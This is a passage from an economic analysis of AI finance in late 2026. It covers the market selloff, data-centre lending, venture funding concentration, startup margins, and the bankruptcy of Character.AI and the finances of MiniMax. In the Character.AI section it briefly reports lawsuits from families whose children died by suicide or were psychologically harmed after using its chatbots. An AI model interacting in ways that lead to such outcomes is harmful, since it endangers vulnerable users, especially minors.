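In the midterm elections of November 3, voters approved limits on data centres in 44 places, and Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The Dow Jones index rose 3 percent the next day, but on November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5 percent. The chip maker AMD fell 17.3 percent, CoreWeave 9.8 percent and Nvidia 9.3 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2 and 4 percent.

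By November 9 some banks that had competed for AI loans weeks earlier were reluctant to make new ones, even with a guarantee from Anthropic or Google, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. Neither company commented. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters the reason was that lenders' books were full after a year of "unbridled enthusiasm". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after 33 years. By November 17 Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion in market value since its October record.

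### Interest rates, politics, bond supply and demand

Safe interest rates explain little of what happened between mid-September and December. The ten-year yield was 4.95 percent on September 17 and 4.98 percent on December 1, while the spread on data-centre projects widened by more than a point. On November 5 the yield fell from 4.90 to 4.84 percent, whereas a selloff triggered by fear of higher rates would usually raise it. Rates may have mattered more in early October, when the yield reached 5.36 percent. The level of rates also matters, because a project that can barely pay 8 percent has no room for a wider spread.

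Politics is the explanation that best fits the timing of the November fall, although the Dow's 3 percent rise on November 4 shows that investors did not at first treat the election results as bad news. Goldman Sachs estimated that local bans could affect about 45 percent of planned US data-centre capacity, more than half of it in Texas, whose governor-elect has talked about pausing new projects. Its economists expected the bans to be brief and thought federal limits were unlikely. A ban does the most harm to companies that have borrowed to build and cannot yet collect rent. It could even help owners of finished data centres by keeping competitors out.

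Few investors doubt that Microsoft or Alphabet can repay, so the strongest companies' spreads have probably widened because they are selling so many bonds. The spread on the five builders' ten-year bonds has widened by about 0.5 percentage points this year, compared with about 0.2 for high-quality industrial companies with no link to AI. In November, AI borrowers had to offer about 0.18 points more on new bonds than their existing bonds yielded, while other companies offered less than 0.07 more.

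None of these explains why lenders treat AI borrowers so differently from one another. Oracle sells bonds in the same market as Microsoft and pays the same safe rate, but its spread has widened twelve times as much as Microsoft's. Lenders must doubt that the customers for its new data centres will pay enough, or that Oracle could service its debts if they did not. In October, Levin described the fear as revenue growth slowing "from spectacular to simply great", which would still leave companies that had borrowed in expectation of spectacular growth unable to repay.

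Warsh's evidence of widening spreads therefore supports a narrower claim than he made. Lenders have become more selective, but the quarter-point increase in September can explain only a small part of that change. Donovan is right about the largest builders, which sold $67 billion of bonds in a week at some of the highest long-term rates in two decades.

### Share prices in 2000 and 2026

James Mackintosh, a Wall Street Journal columnist, compared the autumn falls with those of the dot-com crash in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (November 22, 2026), which looked at seven technology companies prominent in both periods.

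| Company | Fall from its 2000 high to the end of that year | Fall from its 2026 high to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The fall averaged 52 percent in 2000 and 51 percent in 2026. Nvidia's figure for 2026 is the least certain, because Minevich put its fall at just over 30 percent four days earlier.

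The resemblance is weaker for the market as a whole. By the end of 2000 the Nasdaq Composite had lost about half its value, while on November 5, 2026 it was 11.9 percent below its October record. Six of Mackintosh's seven companies mainly make chips, storage or network equipment, whose sales rise and fall with construction, and the seventh is Oracle. He leaves out the four largest builders, whose shares fell much less on November 5. In 2000 the fall spread well beyond equipment sellers.

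Mackintosh thinks the main difference from the dot-com crash so far is the economy, since that crash led to a recession in 2001 that caused a second deep fall in share prices. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman interprets the 2026 fall as a bubble bursting, but he is less confident than he was about housing 20 years ago because AI is a radically new technology.

The Federal Reserve also has less freedom to cut its rate than it had in 2001, when it made eleven cuts. In December 2026, with inflation far above its target, it is about to raise the rate. Levin thinks traders would stop expecting the increase only if spreads widened enough to make companies cut their building plans. AI companies therefore cannot count on lower rates soon, although the 2001 cuts did little to revive funding for the dot-coms.

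### Whom a lending freeze would reach first

A lending freeze would first stop companies in the middle of construction. Suppose Kiln has borrowed and spent half of its $10 billion when its lenders refuse the rest. It owes $400 million a year in interest on a site that earns nothing, and few buyers want a half-built data centre when credit is scarce. Unlike a software startup, it cannot save itself by cutting advertising. Companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius have several such projects, but rent from their finished centres can help pay for them. Developers with one site and no other income are even more exposed. Global Crossing had already finished its cables but still failed in 2002, because the price of capacity collapsed.

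Oracle would come next. It has a profitable software business and could stop building, but it would then fail to deliver computing it has promised to customers. In the freeze, OpenAI would run short of computing capacity before it ran short of cash, because its partners borrow to build the data centres it plans to use.

A freeze could also reduce the money OpenAI gets from shareholders, because SoftBank, one of its largest investors, borrows from bond investors to buy OpenAI's shares. Anthropic has more protection because of the cash from its November listing, but it plans to buy chips and equip some data centres itself, and lenders' reluctance to accept its guarantee would make that more expensive.

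Chip makers would lose sales, and Nvidia might at the same time have to pay OpenAI's rent in Ohio and buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could keep building longer using their operating cash, but at this year's pace of spending they would have to cut back too. Those cuts would also affect AI developers that need little credit, because the four companies supply much of their computing and have financed many of their largest funding rounds.

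## 2026: smaller AI startups and the concentration of funding

US startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year. Rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5 percent of it (Stanford, Zheng and Gao 2026, *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*). The table uses their data, with the amounts for smaller rounds in 2024 and 2025 calculated from their percentages.

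| US venture investment ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All startups | 215.2 | 319.2 | 412.7 |
| AI startups | 115.8 | 209.0 | 355.9 |
| Other startups | 99.4 | 110.2 | 56.8 |
| Rounds under $100 million | 94.3 | 105.7 | 51.4 |
| Share of money in rounds under $100 million | 43.8% | 33.1% | 12.5% |

At the first-half pace, rounds under $100 million would raise about $103 billion in 2026, slightly less than in 2025. Their share of the total fell sharply because a few companies raised far more. The average across all rounds was about $43 million, but rounds under $100 million averaged $5 million to $6 million.

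OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). That was almost half of all US investment in the first half of the year. Without another group of rounds that large, US investment fell from about $267 billion in the first quarter to $146 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third. AI's share also fell, from 86 percent in the first half to roughly 69 percent in the third quarter.

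Raising a first round is easier than ever. Stanford and colleagues estimate that 5,674 US startups raised one in the first half of 2026, a record pace, partly because AI coding tools have made software cheaper to build. Later rounds depend on fewer investors, since five firms raised 73.1 percent of the new money for US venture funds in the first quarter.

### Why the totals differ

Crunchbase, which tracks startups, counted $679 billion of venture funding worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Huxiu. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a total about 3 percent higher. The gap is wider for the third quarter. Crunchbase counted $159 billion, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026), while the accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion, according to *AI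 megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026).

KPMG takes its deals from PitchBook's database, so its total is not an independent check on PitchBook's. Crunchbase keeps its own database and includes some private equity rounds in companies that have already raised venture money. Totals also change over time. Crunchbase's third-quarter figures date from October 2, two days after the quarter ended, and databases keep adding deals for months. Since January, PitchBook has lowered its US total for 2025 from $339 billion to $319 billion.

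Large rounds can also include money that investors had promised earlier. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May included $15 billion of earlier commitments. Counting or excluding them changes the funding total by more than the $12 billion difference between KPMG's and Crunchbase's third-quarter figures.

Late reporting also affects the number of deals. The worldwide count fell 23 percent, but Stanford and colleagues estimate 9,646 US deals in the first half of 2026, compared with 16,348 in all of 2025. Their estimate includes deals that PitchBook has not yet recorded, about 2,100 by the numbers they give for AI. Late reporting may therefore explain part of the worldwide fall, and any real fall happened mostly outside the United States.

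### What old valuations are worth

In 2026 buyers were still paying far less than the official valuation for shares in startups that last raised money in 2021 or 2022. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports PitchBook's figures from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. The median discount was 59.1 percent for companies that last raised in 2021, 54.1 percent for 2022 and 4.7 percent for 2025, with no discount for 2026. At the median discount, a startup valued at $1 billion in 2021 would be worth about $410 million.

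Dina argues that buyers are pricing startups by the year of their last funding round and not by the business. PitchBook's explanation partly supports this, since buyers of old shares have no recent price to go by and little right to see the company's accounts. But the startups that were doing well mostly raised again after 2021, so those that did not are probably weaker on average. The discount can also become a real loss, as when Capital One agreed to buy Brex, which issues company credit cards, for $5.2 billion, about 58 percent below its 2022 valuation of $12.3 billion.

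AI startups have mostly avoided such discounts by raising money often. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies, reports a median of seven months between rounds in 2026, down from 15 months in 2021. Startups that rely on frequent rounds are vulnerable to delays. A startup that raises ten months of cash because it expects a new round in seven would be without cash for five months if the interval returned to 15.

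The same study suggests that funding for one kind of AI startup can fall while the industry as a whole keeps growing. Record total funding therefore does little for startups that investors have lost interest in. Companies selling AI for office automation, for example, raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but an average of less than $700 million a year over the next two years.

### Building on another company's model

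Many AI startups sell products that run on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer. They avoid the cost of training, but they pay the developer for every request, so their gross margin depends on the developer's prices and on how much their customers use the product.

Suppose an invented company, Quill, sells a writing assistant for $20 a month. The average customer makes 400 requests a month, and Quill's supplier charges 3 cents for each. Serving that customer costs $12, which leaves a gross margin of 40 percent.

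| What changes | Monthly cost per customer | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12 | 40% |
| The supplier halves its price | $6 | 70% |
| The supplier raises its price by half | $18 | 10% |
| A new feature triples the use of the model | $36 | −80% |
| Use triples and the supplier halves its price | $18 | 10% |

A flat monthly price adds another problem, because some customers cost much more to serve than others. Of ten Quill customers, nine might cost $6 each and the tenth $66, an average of $12. If five of the light users leave for a cheaper rival, the average rises to $18, although no one has changed how they use the product. Quill can avoid this by charging for use, but customers then pay more as they use the product more, and some will look for a cheaper one.

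Few such companies publish accounts, so most known margins come from press reports. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, cost users $10 a month and lost an average of more than $20 a month per user. Microsoft could afford these losses, but a startup with the same figures would be in Sieve's position, losing more with every customer.

The Information reported that Replit, a startup whose software agent builds applications for its customers, had a gross margin of 36 percent in February 2025 and minus 14 percent in April, after it released an agent that worked longer on each request. By July the margin had recovered to 23 percent. Replit also began charging based on the amount of work each request took.

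Cursor, another coding startup, changed its $20 monthly plan in June 2025. Instead of a fixed number of requests, customers now received $20 worth of model use at the suppliers' list prices. A customer who used the whole allowance brought Cursor no gross profit unless its suppliers gave it a discount. Cursor has since trained its own models, which makes it less dependent on suppliers. In 2026, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion despite the startup's thin margins.

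Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to coding startups but also compete with them by selling their own coding assistants, and neither has to pay another developer's profit margin. Both companies may raise prices if investors stop covering their losses, so a startup that never borrows could still suffer from a funding shortage at its supplier. So far, though, competition has mostly pushed the suppliers' prices down.

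### Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and it trained its own models. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

In August 2024, both of Character.AI's founders returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). The deal was similar to those Microsoft and Amazon made with Inflection and Adept that year, but paid far more. If the whole fee went to shareholders, those who bought in 2023 received up to 2.7 times their money in about a year and a half. Employees then owned most of the company, according to AiNews' *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding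 Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. Its venture investors had therefore mostly been repaid two years before it failed.

In 2025 Character.AI looked for a buyer or for hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding at a valuation above $1 billion. It had 20 million monthly users and expected its revenue to reach $50 million a year. Most of its revenue came from a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

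Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a history of its finances, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises his account from reporting by the news site 404 Media. Monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million, which the table compares with the average monthly cost of computing.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
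|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per month ($ million) | 13.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue, at peak revenue | $2.60 | $1.89 | $1.32 |

Even in its best month, Character.AI did not earn enough to pay for computing at the 2026 rate, let alone salaries. Some of its computing in 2024 was for training, but the company later stopped developing its own large models and adapted freely available ones, so by 2026 most of the computing cost probably came from answering users.

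Too few of those users paid to cover computing costs. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month from about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4 percent of 20 million users. Computing cost about 50 cents per user per month in 2025, so roughly 5 percent of users would have had to subscribe. The company introduced advertising in mid-2025, but it did not make up the difference.

Character.AI also faced lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm after using its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits without admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026). Regulators were pressing for age checks, and Disney had demanded that the company stop using Disney characters.

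Character.AI's banker approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which the company could not use (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The banker blamed the lawsuits and regulation. Disney then hired 66 of the company's 86 employees (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Character.AI still had $59.4 million in cash when it filed, enough for about seven months at its losses of $8 million to $9 million a month.

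Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, an entity backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, opened the bidding for Character.ai's app at $10 million (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected because the app's data include the chats of about 2.1 million minors. The company announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (The News International, 2026), and a court still has to approve the sale. Disney is paying another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Together the two bids come to about 5 percent of the company's 2023 valuation.

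Funding conditions explain little of Character.AI's bankruptcy, which Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, calls one of the first dominoes of an AI bubble. The company failed to raise money in 2025, when investors put more into AI startups than ever before, and the Federal Reserve raised its rate only four weeks before the bankruptcy. The lawsuits deterred buyers and added costs, but the company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without them. More funding could have postponed the bankruptcy, as it has for other loss-making developers, but lower interest rates would not have made users pay.

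The bankruptcy is weaker evidence about AI companies in general than Koebler's title suggests. OpenAI's losses come from research and sales, not from serving its customers. Character.AI had a more basic problem, since serving its app's many users cost more than the app earned.

### MiniMax

MiniMax, the Chinese model developer whose sales claims investors questioned in August, has a similar app called Talkie and also sells access to its models. It had to publish accounts when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, revenue was $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025.

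| Business | Share of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps, including Talkie | 71% | 4.7% |
| Model access for developers and businesses | 29% | 69.4% |
| Whole company | 100% | 23.3% |

MiniMax made a gross profit on both its apps and its sales to developers, but almost all of it came from the developer business, which was smaller. The apps barely covered their running costs. Developers pay for each request, so revenue rises as they use the model more, but heavier use by an app's free users only adds to costs.

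MiniMax's gross profit of about $12 million covered only a small part of its research costs of about $180 million. At a 23 percent gross margin, it would need revenue of about $86 million a month to cover $20 million of monthly research. In the first half of 2026 it took in about $19 million a month. If all its sales earned the higher margin on model access, it would need $29 million a month. Its research spending has probably risen above $20 million a month, which would raise the revenue needed in both cases.

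At the end of September 2025 MiniMax had about $1.05 billion, enough for 37 months at its rate of spending, and its stock market listing added roughly $600 million. It can go several years without new investors, but only because earlier ones put in so much money. Its sales are far from covering the cost of its next model.

### Shutdowns and sales

AI startups that run out of money often find a buyer. In Huxiu's study, 97 AI companies have closed, listed or changed hands since 2023, and larger companies absorbed 70 percent of them. Among startups selling generative AI applications, they absorbed 19 out of 21. The overall share has stayed between 60 and 83 percent since before 2010, although Huxiu expected it to have risen in recent years. The study's list favours well-known companies, so it misses many small startups that closed unnoticed.

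The count of sales does not distinguish successes from rescues. Two AI startups, Reflection and Decart, were in talks in October to sell to Nvidia and Amazon, according to PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026). Both potential buyers had plenty of cash. If large technology companies cut spending, startups will lose their most likely exit just when they find it harder to raise a round.

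Shutdown counts are less reliable. ElevenFlo's *Creativemass* cites 966 closures of venture-backed companies in 2024, up 25.6 percent from 2023, but that figure covers all industries and predates the largest AI rounds. It is also small compared with the more than 10,000 US startups on course to raise a first round this year, many of which will not have had time to fail.

Bridge rounds are even harder to count because companies seldom announce them. In the Q2 2026 *Venture Monitor*, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan cites as an indirect sign the unusually large number of startups, outside the favoured AI companies, that keep the terms of their rounds secret. Undisclosed terms often include a lower or unchanged valuation, or extra protection for investors against losses.

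### Which startups can live without new investors

A startup can survive without new investors if its gross profit covers staff and other fixed costs once it stops spending on growth. Quill makes a gross profit of $8 a month per customer. With 50,000 customers, that is $400,000 a month, enough to employ about 24 people at $200,000 a year each. If Quill raises a large round and hires 100 people, it needs more than 200,000 customers to support itself, so raising money can make a sound business dependent on raising more.

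Startups with a positive margin on each customer and a small staff pass this test, and higher interest rates hardly affect them. Replit's margins in 2025 were high enough for it to pass at some size, although margins alone do not show whether it covered its staff costs. A company that sells below cost, as Character.AI did, fails the test at any size. MiniMax could pass it only by cutting research sharply.

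Rick Zullo, who runs the small venture firm Equal Ventures, divides its investments into "cash cows" that need no more venture money and companies that grow fast enough to justify it. But he complains that later investors ignore steady companies that earn their own cash, so these come to look like "zombies" in a venture portfolio. They can stay in business for years while the funds that backed them wait for an exit.
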